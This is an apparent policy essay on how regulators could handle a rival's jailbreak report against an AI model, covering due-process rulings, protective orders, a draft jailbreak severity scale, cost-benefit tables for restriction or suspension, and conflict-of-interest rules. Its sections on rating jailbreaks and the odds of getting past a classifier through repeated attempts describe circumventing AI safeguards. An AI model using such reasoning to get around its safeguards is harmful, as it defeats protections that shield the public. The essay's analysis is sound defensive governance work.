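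The D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously for the company in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). It held that the government had violated Ralls's right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, according to the law firm Hunton's *DC Circuit Finds Buyers in Transactions Under Exon-Florio Review*. The government should have shown Ralls the unclassified material it relied on and given the company a chance to rebut it. It did not have to disclose classified evidence, as the law firm Morgan Lewis's *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* notes.

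After Ralls won access, the government handed over 3,487 pages that November, according to *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, a law-firm article, but it did not withdraw its demand that Ralls sell the wind farms.

The second case began in February 2018, when the pencil company Dixon Ticonderoga told US customs that a competing importer, Royal Brush, was passing off Chinese pencils as Philippine ones to avoid duties. A customs official visited the factory in the Philippines and reported that his photographs gave "a clear story line of repacked Chinese pencils". Customs removed every photograph from the copy of his report it gave Royal Brush. After a second visit, customs concluded that the factory couldn't make as many pencils as it had supposedly shipped, but withheld the figures behind that conclusion. It also refused to accept rebuttal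 evidence.

A lower court ordered customs to summarise what it had withheld. Customs replaced photographs with captions such as "photo of a different sign" and production figures with the word "number", so nobody could have rebutted the evidence from the summary. In *Royal Brush Manufacturing, Inc. v. United States* (2023), the Federal Circuit held that customs had violated due process, and said it knew of no ruling that exempted confidential business information from the duty to disclose. It rejected the government's argument, as corrected in the court's *Errata* (2023), that the government could not share such information unless a statute or regulation authorised a protective order. By then, Royal Brush's lawyers had seen the full reports under a protective order from the lower court.

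### Whether the rulings cover an export-control letter

Neither ruling concerned a letter like the one Anthropic received, but Anthropic would have had a good argument. The letter applied to one developer and depended on facts about its product. The best-known evidence was a private company's report, which is not classified merely because its author wants to keep it confidential.

A challenge would probably go to a federal court in Washington, where Ralls is binding. A different court, which mainly hears trade and patent appeals, decided Royal Brush, so judges in Washington could follow its reasoning but would not have to. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agency decisions, so a developer would have to rely largely on the Constitution or argue that the department had exceeded its powers.

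The government can respond that due process protects only certain interests, such as property, and cite the Supreme Court's statement more than a century ago that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. In Royal Brush, the government conceded that importers were entitled to due process, and it need not concede the same for exporters. But the June letter also cut off foreign nationals inside the United States and disrupted a business that was already running. In Ralls, the judges rejected a similar argument that the company had no protected interest because it had bought the wind farms knowing that the government might object.

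The government could also argue that it was making policy rather than judging a company. The Federal Circuit noted that the duty to disclose may not apply to legislative proceedings, such as setting a duty rate for a whole product. This argument would fit a published rule for every model above some capability level much better than a private letter about two models.

The government's best argument is that courts often let agencies act first in an emergency and hear the other side afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a regulator to suspend a bank's president without a prior hearing, under a law that promised him one within 30 days. A grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had found some reason for suspicion. Having a neutral party reproduce the evaluator's results could serve the same purpose before the government imposes an emergency restriction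 on a model.

Anthropic got some of what *Ralls* requires, but only after it had shut the models down. A source close to Anthropic said company staff had met officials online every day since the first contact (*Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Washington Examiner, 2026). A court would probably require the government to disclose a report like Amazon's within days or weeks of an order, but not necessarily beforehand.

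One of Anthropic's customers, the legal software maker Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which gave the judge less reason to rule.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The government argues that it can lift a mistaken suspension, but cannot undo the damage if it waits and attackers use a dangerous jailbreak. Loveless, an export lawyer who found the government's case convincing, calls a fast suspension "the conservative move" in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, since it stops the export first and leaves the technical merits for later. Officials also say they tried persuasion first, and one blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

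Keeping evidence secret can be justified. Evidence from an intelligence agency may reveal the agency's methods, and news of a bypass may encourage attackers to look for it. Companies may also be less willing to report a flaw if the developer will see everything they send.

These reasons are strongest in the cases "is-informed" letters usually cover. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published a wider rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A seller with advance warning could rush its stock out of the country. Anthropic had no stock to ship and could switch off the models within hours, though users expecting a ban might have rushed to copy the models' answers.

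None of this explains why officials could not show Anthropic the evidence. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, as Herrera and Nolan found, so sending the company the report would have revealed little and taken no extra time. The letter also gave few reasons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

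Courts already have a fast, evidence-based procedure for emergencies, the temporary restraining order. *The Off Switch*, a commentary by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, says the Fable 5 order made a temporary restraining order look lengthy. A federal judge can issue a restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, but only if someone swears to specific facts that show immediate and irreparable harm. It normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The same conditions would have placed very little burden on the government in June.

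Several groups want Congress or the administration to adopt rules of this kind. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes written notice, a chance to respond and repair the problem, fixed timelines and an appeal. It also warns that companies may become less open about flaws if disclosing them leads to recalls. An article in War on the Rocks calls for a new agency, established by law, to review the security of AI models.

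### Protective orders in trade cases

Developers and submitters both have secrets they won't want a competitor to see. American trade cases have a long-standing solution. When a manufacturer complains that foreign competitors are selling goods at unfairly low prices, both sides have to give the government their costs, prices and customer lists. The Commerce Department and the International Trade Commission, which decide such cases, let each side's outside lawyers see the other side's confidential information under a protective order.

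A company that files confidential information marks it and also files a public version. Lawyers who want the full version must promise not to show it to anyone, including their clients, without permission, and must not take part in their clients' decisions about matters such as prices. They can then use the information in confidential arguments, and must return or destroy it when the case ends. The agencies can bar a lawyer who breaks the rules from practising before them for up to seven years.

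Customs had no such system when it investigated Royal Brush. Four months after the ruling, the government asked the same court to send back another case so it could reconsider access to confidential information, according to Trade Law Daily's *US Asks CAFC for Remand to Grant EAPA Parties to Access* (2023). The law firm Mayer Brown had expected customs to copy the Commerce Department's orders (*Federal Circuit*, 2023), and customs introduced its own version in 2024.

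For an AI model, the regulator would have to divide the evidence differently. The developer's engineers need the prompts and answers to fix the flaw, so those can't go to lawyers alone. The submitter's financial records, unpublished test methods and private code can go to the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts, who would tell the developer only whether the tests were sound. The submitter's lawyers and experts could examine the design of the developer's safeguards in the same way.

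Under this system, a lawyer who can't discuss a document with the client may miss an error that an engineer would notice at once, and a small developer may not be able to afford outside experts. Lawyers also breach confidentiality. The International Trade Commission regularly publishes summaries of breaches, and many are accidents, such as leaving confidential figures in a public filing. A leaked jailbreak could do wider harm than a leaked price list, which harms one company, because it could help thousands of attackers. The experts should therefore read the most dangerous material on the regulator's own computers.

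### The party system in air-accident inquiries

A regulator that needs technical help from organisations with a stake in the result can accept it without letting them decide that result. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, invites the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer, the pilots' union and other organisations with relevant expertise to send technical staff. It calls these organisations parties, and it excludes lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or people seeking damages.

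The parties' experts help to collect and check the facts. They work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator and assigned a subject such as the engines or the flight recorders. The board's own staff write the analysis without them, and its members vote on the probable cause. A party may propose conclusions in writing, but the board can reject them. Lawyers cannot use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies one less reason to hold back.

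Under a similar system, CAISI would have run an in-person meeting where Amazon's researchers explained their tests and Anthropic's engineers explained the safeguards. Both companies could then have proposed conclusions, and CAISI would have written the final version.

Critics of the party system argue that whoever supplies the facts can still shape the conclusion. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND Corporation study from 2000, warned that the companies most useful to an investigation are often the ones victims' families will sue. It recommended that the NTSB draw more on independent experts. Families have no comparable role because the rules exclude people with claims for damages.

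A host with a strict information barrier could fail to hand over evidence because one division does not know what another has. Investigators traced the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, to a fuel tank, for example, but it was 1999 before Boeing gave them a 1980 study of overheating tanks on a military version of the plane. Boeing said its commercial division had not known about the study. A host's signed submission should therefore cover what every relevant division knows.

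The NTSB has still reached conclusions that a manufacturer opposed. After a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, Boeing pointed to the pilots' actions, but the board concluded in 1999 that a jammed valve had probably moved the rudder the wrong way. The investigation took more than four years, and a dispute over an AI model would have to be resolved much faster.

The NTSB can also punish a party to an investigation for trying to influence the public account. In June 2024, Boeing gave reporters unpublished details about the investigation of a door panel that had blown off one of its aircraft in flight. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering, but kept the company as a party because it still needed Boeing's knowledge. An AI regulator would often need a developer's knowledge too, but could more freely impose such a penalty if its own testers could run the preserved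 model without the developer's help.

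## Rating severity and choosing a response

Neutral testers can establish what a jailbreak does, but the regulator still has to judge how serious it is and decide what to do. In June, officials and Anthropic had no common scale for rating severity.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes:

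- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work, or greatly speeds it up, and would have severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
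- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, scores 0.

Scorers rate capability gain first. If it is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Otherwise, they add up the four numbers to get a provisional level, which they may use judgement to raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

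*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0. Anthropic also cites Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now be CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

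Because scorers add the four numbers, a public, easy-to-use jailbreak that barely helps attackers can score higher than a secret, hard-to-use one that gives them expert-level help. Allowing the score to be raised partly corrects this. The ban on lowering it prevents a developer from arguing for a lower score, but it also keeps a rival's inflated score in place. Scorers should therefore be able to recalculate the total if one of the four numbers turns out to be wrong.

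CNAS proposed four axes of its own a few days earlier, without points or a formula:

| CNAS axis | Closest CJS axis | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Breadth | CNAS counts unrelated fields, such as biological weapons; CJS covers only cyberattacks |
| Depth | None | CNAS considers whether the jailbreak survives a long conversation or a long task by an AI agent |
| Unlocks | Capability gain | CNAS rates material that is already available as low but doesn't stop the assessment there |
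| Diffusion | Discoverability | CNAS also considers how many people could reproduce the jailbreak |

Depth, meaning how long a jailbreak keeps working, would be a useful addition to CJS. A jailbreak that lasts for one answer gives an attacker some advice, but if it lasts through hours of independent work, the model could carry out much of the attack.

The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a rating system too. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which makes it similar to the CJS draft. No government appears to have adopted either scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies and national laboratories publish official hazard levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological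 laboratories. These levels would rate models rather than jailbreaks, so a regulator would still need a scale like CJS.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

Based on Anthropic's published comparison, Amazon's finding is CJS-0. If weaker models could do the same work, the capability gain is zero and the other axes don't affect the rating.

The exploit demonstration is the weakest part of this case. Anthropic lists exploit development among the "high-risk" activities that Fable 5 should block, so the classifiers arguably failed at something important even if Claude Haiku 4.5 could have written the same code. A regulator should record a safeguard's failure separately from its severity, because the same gap might later let through something worse.

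If a scorer distrusted Anthropic's comparison and gave the finding 1 for capability gain, the finding would probably rate as low or somewhat higher overall. Breadth would probably score above zero, since the model reportedly found bugs in at least four programs. Discoverability would score low while Amazon kept the technique confidential. Ease of weaponisation is unknown because neither company has published how many attempts the researchers needed.

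A rating near the top of the scale would require a test in which the technique got Fable 5 to do something only Mythos could otherwise do, and nobody has published such a test. The public evidence therefore supports a rating at or near zero, but the capability gain could turn out to be larger.

### How an interested scorer can change the rating

The choice of comparison models matters most because it can end the scoring at the first step. Suppose each weaker model finds a particular flaw in 10% of its attempts. A rival who tests one of them once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail, while a developer who tests eight of them ten times each will almost certainly see at least one success.

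An attacker who can't tell which answer is right gains little from one success in 80 attempts. Under the CJS draft, a jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if an expert has to sort its good answers from its bad ones. Scorers should apply the same rule to the comparison models, and compare success rates instead of each model's best result.

Scorers also have to decide whether a jailbroken competitor counts as an existing tool. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. If scorers counted those two, the worst-protected models on the market would set the baseline, making jailbreaks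 of better-protected models look harmless. Comparing a jailbroken model with what other models do without a jailbreak would be better. The regulator can take competitors' weak safeguards into account later, when it estimates how much harm a restriction would prevent.

Even the choice of severity scale can favour one side. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on more companies' models, while CJS rates a finding as less severe if other models can already do the same work. If Amazon's technique also worked on several competing models, its 0DIN score would rise while its CJS score could stay at zero. 0DIN's method measures how widespread a weakness is, and CJS measures what it adds to an attacker's abilities. Both approaches are reasonable, but a regulator should choose between them before it sees a finding.

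The other axes can also be manipulated. A rival can raise the breadth score by counting small variations as separate tasks, and can raise discoverability from zero to full marks by publishing the technique. Developers, in contrast, push for lower ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even established outside testers find that AI companies contest the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update safeguards. Neutral testers should therefore do the scoring, using a list of comparison models that the regulator fixed in advance, and let the submitter and the developer comment in writing.

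### From watching to suspension

A severity score shouldn't trigger a response automatically. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired CJS, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains that US agencies long used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores didn't reflect whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the affected system. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a broader decision framework. Context matters for jailbreaks too, because a jailbroken model with access to a company's live systems can do far more damage than a jailbroken customer service chatbot.

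CNAS lists patching, wider corrections to safeguards, access only for users with a verified identity, and a public cut-off. With watching added as the mildest response, the evidence for each might be:

| Response | What happens | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The developer looks for the technique in its usage records | Any credible tip, including an anonymous one |
| Patch | The developer blocks the technique or strengthens its safeguards more widely | Records complete enough for the developer to repeat the test |
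| Restrict some users | Only verified customers can use the risky functions, for a fixed period | A complete signed submission that points to a serious capability gain, and a chance for the developer to respond |
| Suspend | The model goes offline for everyone | A neutral reproduction and a comparison with other models, or clear signs of an attack under way |

The regulator should ask how well a patch works against repeated attempts. If a patch blocks 99% of attempts, slightly less than Anthropic reports for its new classifier, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors for misuse, which should catch some people who keep trying.

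Restrictions can cover what a model is used for as well as who uses it. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A regulator could ask a developer to send every security-related request from unverified users to a weaker model for a few days, which wouldn't affect most customers' work. In June, such a restriction wouldn't have required Anthropic to check anyone's nationality.

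A report from an interested party can justify any response short of suspension, even if no one has reproduced its findings. A rival's assurance that an attack is coming isn't enough to suspend the model. If attackers are already using the reported technique, the regulator may have to suspend the model before anyone reproduces the test, but victims' reports or the developer's usage records would then provide evidence that doesn't come from the rival.

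### A one-week decision

An example with invented figures shows how the evidence affects the choice of response. A regulator is considering a one-week measure. If the reported flaw is real, attackers have a 10% chance of exploiting it that week and causing $10 billion of harm. Suspending the model would prevent 90% of the harm and cost $630 million, or $90 million a day, which is about Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026. Restricting the risky functions to verified customers would prevent 60% of the harm and cost $35 million.

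A measure pays for itself when the chance of harm is greater than the measure's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. This threshold is 7% for suspension ($630 million divided by $9 billion) and about 0.6% for restriction ($35 million divided by $6 billion).

In the earlier example of 4,000 models, a rival's report was correct about 14% of the time on its own and 74% of the time after a neutral tester reproduced it. Multiplying these rates by the 10% chance of exploitation gives a 1.4% chance of harm before reproduction and 7.4% after.

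| Evidence | Chance of harm | Net benefit of restricting | Net benefit of suspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.5% | −$5 million | −$585 million |
| Rival's report alone | 1.4% | +$49 million | −$504 million |
| Reproduced, but half of the rival's false alarms concern things weaker models can also do | 2.1% | +$91 million | −$441 million |
| Reproduced, without that problem | 7.4% | +$409 million | +$36 million |
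| Neutral tester finds nothing | 0.2% | −$25 million | −$616 million |

The rival's report alone justifies restriction. A reproduced report barely justifies suspension, and only if the sole alternative is to do nothing. The third row shows why repeating the prompts isn't enough for suspension without a comparison with other models.

Even after a successful reproduction, restricting the model is much better than suspending it. Suspension would prevent another 30% of the harm but cost $595 million more, which is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above about 20%. On these figures, the chance is at most 10%, even if the flaw is certainly real. Suspension therefore makes sense only if the developer has no workable way to restrict the model, or if an attack is much more likely or more harmful than the example assumes.

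The regulator can also decide day by day. If the danger is spread evenly over the week, the expected harm based on a rival's report alone is about $20 million a day. Restricting the model for the first day costs $5 million and prevents $12 million of harm, while suspending it costs $90 million and prevents $18 million. The regulator can restrict the model immediately, wait for the neutral testers, and lift the restriction if they find nothing. But the first day could be more dangerous than the rest if news of the flaw sets off a rush of attacks.

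The severity rating affects the choice of response by changing the estimate of harm. Suppose a CJS-4 jailbreak would cause $10 billion in harm, and each lower level would cause a fifth as much as the level above it. A reproduced CJS-3 finding would then put $2 billion at risk, which would justify restriction but not suspension. A CJS-2 finding would put $400 million at risk, which would justify only a patch.

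### Weak points in the example

Nobody knows the true inputs, and the case for suspension depends heavily on them. If the chance of exploitation were 9% instead of 10%, a reproduced report would imply a 6.7% chance of harm, and suspension would no longer be worth its cost. The same would be true if the chance stayed at 10% but the harm were $9 billion. The case for restriction is less sensitive to the inputs. After a report is reproduced, restricting the model would still be better than suspending it even if restriction prevented only 10% of the harm instead of 60%.

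A rival will tend to give high estimates of the harm a flaw could cause, while the developer will tend to give high estimates of the burden of acting on it. The regulator should set standard estimates of both for each kind of flaw before it knows whose model is involved. It should then publish how far those estimates could change without changing its decision, so that outsiders can see whether the decision depends on a guess.

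For catastrophic harms, the same calculation would justify suspending every model permanently. If the possible harm is $1 trillion, suspension is worth its cost when the chance of harm exceeds 0.07%, and the table puts that chance at 0.5% even with no report. A rival could also make the case for suspending any model just by describing a large enough disaster. Still, some disasters would be irreversible, and a regulator may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid them.

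The estimate of harm needs its own evidence. A submitter that claims a catastrophe is possible should set out each step from the model's answer to the disaster, and neutral testers should check the steps that depend on the model. If a step requires materials or access that the attacker is unlikely to have, the estimated chance of exploitation should be lower. If the steps are sound, the regulator could reasonably suspend the model for a day or two while testers finish their work.

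The $630 million also excludes losses to everyone except the developer. For example, customers that use the model to defend their own systems are less protected while it is offline. Suspending the model after a reproduced report is only $36 million better than doing nothing, so a modest loss to customers would cancel the benefit. The developer may lose less than the suspended model's revenue, though, because some customers will switch to its older models.

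Attackers can switch models too. If a third of the harm that suspension would have prevented moved to a competing model with the same weakness, suspension would prevent 60% of the total harm instead of 90%. In the example, it would then prevent no more harm than restriction and cost 18 times as much. The submitter's disclosed results for its own model would help the regulator estimate how much harm would move.

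### Expiry, review and compensation

Other fields of law allow officials to act on incomplete evidence, but usually with conditions. In competition cases, the European Commission can order interim measures if it finds a prima facie infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage. The order must have a fixed term, which the Commission can renew. World Trade Organization rules let a country restrict food imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as the country seeks better evidence and reviews the restriction within a reasonable time.

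For an AI model, the expiry date can follow the timetable for neutral testing. A restriction based on an unreproduced report should lapse after three days, when the comparison with other models is due. A suspension should lapse after seven days, when the regulator's written result is due. Either measure would end automatically unless the regulator renewed it with new written reasons. The countdown should pause if the developer refuses to give testers access, because otherwise the developer could wait for the measure to expire. Delay by whoever submitted the report shouldn't extend the measure.

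At each review, the regulator should ask whether current evidence would justify imposing the measure. If a patch reduces the chance that attackers exploit the reproduced flaw from 10% to 0.5%, the chance of harm falls from 7.4% to about 0.4%, and the benefits of even the restriction no longer outweigh its drawbacks. The regulator should then lift it, even if the developer was uncooperative at first. A regulator that wants to punish a developer's conduct should use a separate procedure.

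Compensation is harder to arrange. A party that obtains a temporary restraining order from an American court normally has to provide security to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrongful, though the federal government is exempt. Requiring a similar deposit from anyone who reports a jailbreak would be a mistake, because a university researcher couldn't afford it and a large rival could treat it as the price of getting a competitor's model suspended.

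Public money is a better source of compensation. Full compensation might make officials too timid, since one mistaken week would cost $630 million in the example, but with no compensation, officials would have little financial reason to consider the developer's losses. A reasonable compromise would be to pay a fixed share of the developer's proven losses, up to a limit, if neutral testers find no serious flaw and the developer cooperated. The government could recover the payment from a submitter that knowingly lied or hid results, but not from one that made an honest mistake.

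## Who must step aside from the decision

Officials, outside experts and hired evaluators can also have interests in a frontier model. A rival may still give evidence because neutral testers will check it. But a restriction often takes effect before anyone checks it, so the people who decide whether to impose it need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than those who give them evidence.

### Giving evidence and deciding on it

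An interested party should be able to describe its tests, answer questions and comment on a draft of the technical findings. It should not be present when officials rate the severity of a flaw, choose a response or draft an order. If officials want more help from it, they should ask in writing, so that its answer goes into the file and the developer can reply.

American law applies this distinction only to people who work for the government. Andy Jassy held no government office, so he had no duty to step aside in June, however much Amazon stood to gain or lose. Only the officials he spoke to could limit his influence.

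Within the government, the law applies according to what people do, regardless of rank. An official who advises, recommends or investigates takes part in a matter, as does the one who signs the order. A CAISI engineer who reproduces a jailbreak and gives an opinion on its severity is therefore subject to the same rules as the commerce secretary.

### Officials with money at stake

The main rule is a criminal statute, the United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), usually called section 208. It bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, an organisation the official helps to run and a prospective employer count as the official's own. An official who starts negotiating for a job at OpenAI must therefore stay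 out of a case that would affect OpenAI's finances. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation was wilful.

The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) explains that the effect on the interest has to be "direct and predictable". An order that takes a developer's main product off the market would easily meet that test for the developer's shares. It is less obvious that the order would meet the test for shares in a large host, because one model is a small part of the host's business.

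Small holdings are exempt. The Office of Government Ethics' *67 FR 12443* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000 for securities of listed companies that are parties to the matter. The limit is $25,000 for companies that are affected but are not parties. Officials may also hold up to $50,000 in funds that concentrate on the affected industry, and any amount in widely diversified funds. Without the last exemption, almost every official with a pension would have to step aside, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia make up a large part of American index funds.

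Suppose an official who owns $20,000 of Amazon shares has to decide on a finding that Amazon submitted about Anthropic. The holding is over the limit if Amazon counts as a party, but the official may decide the case if Amazon is only a source of information. A regulator should settle this in advance by treating anyone who makes a formal submission as a party. The exemption for small holdings doesn't cover shares in private companies, so even a small direct stake in Anthropic would have disqualified an official in June. Anthropic went public in November, so an official may now own up to $15,000 of its shares without being disqualified.

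### Former employers, relatives and friends

An official can have a reason to favour a company without owning any of it. A second rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), covers situations in which a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality. It applies, for example, when a party to the case is a business partner, a close relative, the employer of a spouse, parent or child, or a company the official worked for within the last year. The official should then step aside unless the agency's ethics official finds no real problem or decides that the government's need for this person outweighs the concern.

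In the regulation's examples, a defence official who tests a contractor's aircraft electronics need not step aside if an adult child joins the contractor's human resources department. An official whose lifelong best friend runs the division that makes the engine under test probably should, even though friends are not on the list of covered relationships. A new SEC employee may have to stay out of an insider-trading investigation of a recent employer but could review one of its routine filings. An official's reputation for honesty does not affect whether they should step aside.

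CAISI needs people who have worked at AI companies, so the one-year rule on former employers matters a great deal. Suppose one of its testers left OpenAI eight months ago, and Amazon reports a flaw in an Anthropic model. OpenAI would gain customers if the model went offline, but it is not a party, so the tester has no covered relationship with anyone in the case. The tester could raise the conflict voluntarily under a catch-all provision. An AI regulator should require testers to raise it, by treating the developer's main competitors as parties under its recusal rules.

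One year is also short. Recent presidents had extended the period to two years for their appointees through an ethics pledge, but President Trump revoked the Biden administration's pledge in January 2025. Scott Kupor is a vice-chair of the task force that oversees the government's agreement with six AI companies. Before he joined the government in July 2025, he was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. For someone who left a company that month, the one-year period had ended by the time the task force met the companies in December 2026.

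The impartiality rule applies only to matters that involve specific parties. CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* lists pending cases, contracts, permits and licences as examples and excludes general rulemaking. The impartiality rule would cover a letter to one developer but not a regulation for every model above some capability level. An official with a conflict could therefore help write a general standard that happened to affect only one company. Section 208 is wider, because it can also cover a rule aimed at a small, identifiable group such as frontier developers.

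### Waivers

An official with a disqualifying interest can ask for a waiver from whoever appointed them. The official must disclose the interest in full, and the appointing official must find in writing, before the work begins, that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the official's service. The public can request a copy of the waiver. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* lists factors to consider, including the importance of the person's role, the sensitivity of the matter, whether the person's duties could change, and the size of the holding compared with the person's total wealth. By that last measure, a $5 million stake looks minor if its owner has $500 million, although it is more than 300 times the ordinary exemption.

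David Sacks received two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, while he ran the administration's policy on both as a part-time official. The waivers stated that he had sold or was selling most of his interests in those fields and that the rest met the statutory test. In November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It reported that his filings did not give the investments' remaining value. Many of the companies sold software or hardware and advertised AI features, so the count does not show how many stood to gain from any particular decision. Sacks's spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money.

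Elon Musk owned the AI developer xAI while he was a temporary government official in early 2025. The White House said that he would excuse himself if he came across a conflict of interest, which left him to judge first whether he had one. That May, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that his government efficiency team was expanding the use of xAI's Grok models in federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security denied that the team had pushed department staff to use any particular tool.

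In both cases, either the official himself or the White House that had recruited him judged the conflict. For decisions about a particular model, a better rule would require the Office of Government Ethics to approve any waiver. The agency should publish the waiver and the value of the holding before the official starts work. If a flaw is urgent, another official can decide while the ethics office considers the request.

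### What recusal law leaves out

Section 208 does not bind the president or vice-president, and it does not require other officials to step aside because they are hostile to a company. Under a note to the impartiality rule, officials need not stay out of a matter because of their "political, religious, or moral views". This is sensible, because otherwise an opponent could disqualify most of an elected government. But it left officials who resented Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon free to decide what happened to its models.

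Constitutional law goes slightly further. In 1970, the D.C. Circuit overturned an FTC order against a company that ran finishing schools. The agency's chairman had given a speech about the case while it was pending, and the court asked whether a disinterested observer might conclude that the chairman had judged the facts in advance. That test applies to formal hearings, and a court might well refuse to extend it to an export-control letter. A regulator could still adopt it voluntarily. An official who had publicly committed to a penalty before seeing the evidence would then leave the decision to a colleague.

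An agency's interests are harder to deal with because recusal law applies to individuals. Neither the NSA's reported push for export controls nor the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would have required any employee of either agency to step aside. Both agencies had useful knowledge, so the sensible course is to take their testimony and let another agency decide.

In an essay about testing AI for hidden loyalties, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that this does not go far enough. Every government body able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, which also buys the models, licenses exports of the chips they need and enforces antitrust law. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers. Dillingham and colleagues worry that officials could use this leverage to make models serve them, and that no executive agency would have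 a reason to check whether this had happened. They want Congress to set up its own technical team.

A congressional team would have political interests of its own, and members of Congress could press it to favour companies in their states. It would also be too slow to help in the first day of an emergency. But it could give a very useful second opinion after an order, since it would be independent of the officials who signed it.

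### How the FDA screens its advisers

A regulator that lacks expertise can ask a panel of outsiders for advice. The FDA has long done this for new drugs, and most of its advisers are doctors and researchers who may also work with drug companies. The agency counts voting members as part-time government employees, so section 208 applies to them.

Before a meeting, the FDA lists the companies that the product under discussion could affect, including its maker's competitors. Each adviser then fills in a confidential form about their own interests and those of their family and employer, and staff check it against the list. An adviser with a conflict must stay away unless the agency grants a waiver, certifying that its need for that person outweighs the conflict. This test is easier to meet than the one for ordinary officials, because a large interest can pass if the need is great enough. Under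 guidance from 2008, however, the FDA normally excludes anyone whose combined interests exceed $50,000. It must also publish the details of any waiver before the meeting.

Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined conflicts of interest and voting at 221 meetings of FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser or consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Excluding those people would have made most of the votes somewhat less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed which side had the majority at any meeting.

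Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied votes by almost 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company that made the drug had about 1.5 times the usual odds of voting in its favour. Members who sat on that company's advisory board had nearly five times the usual odds. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

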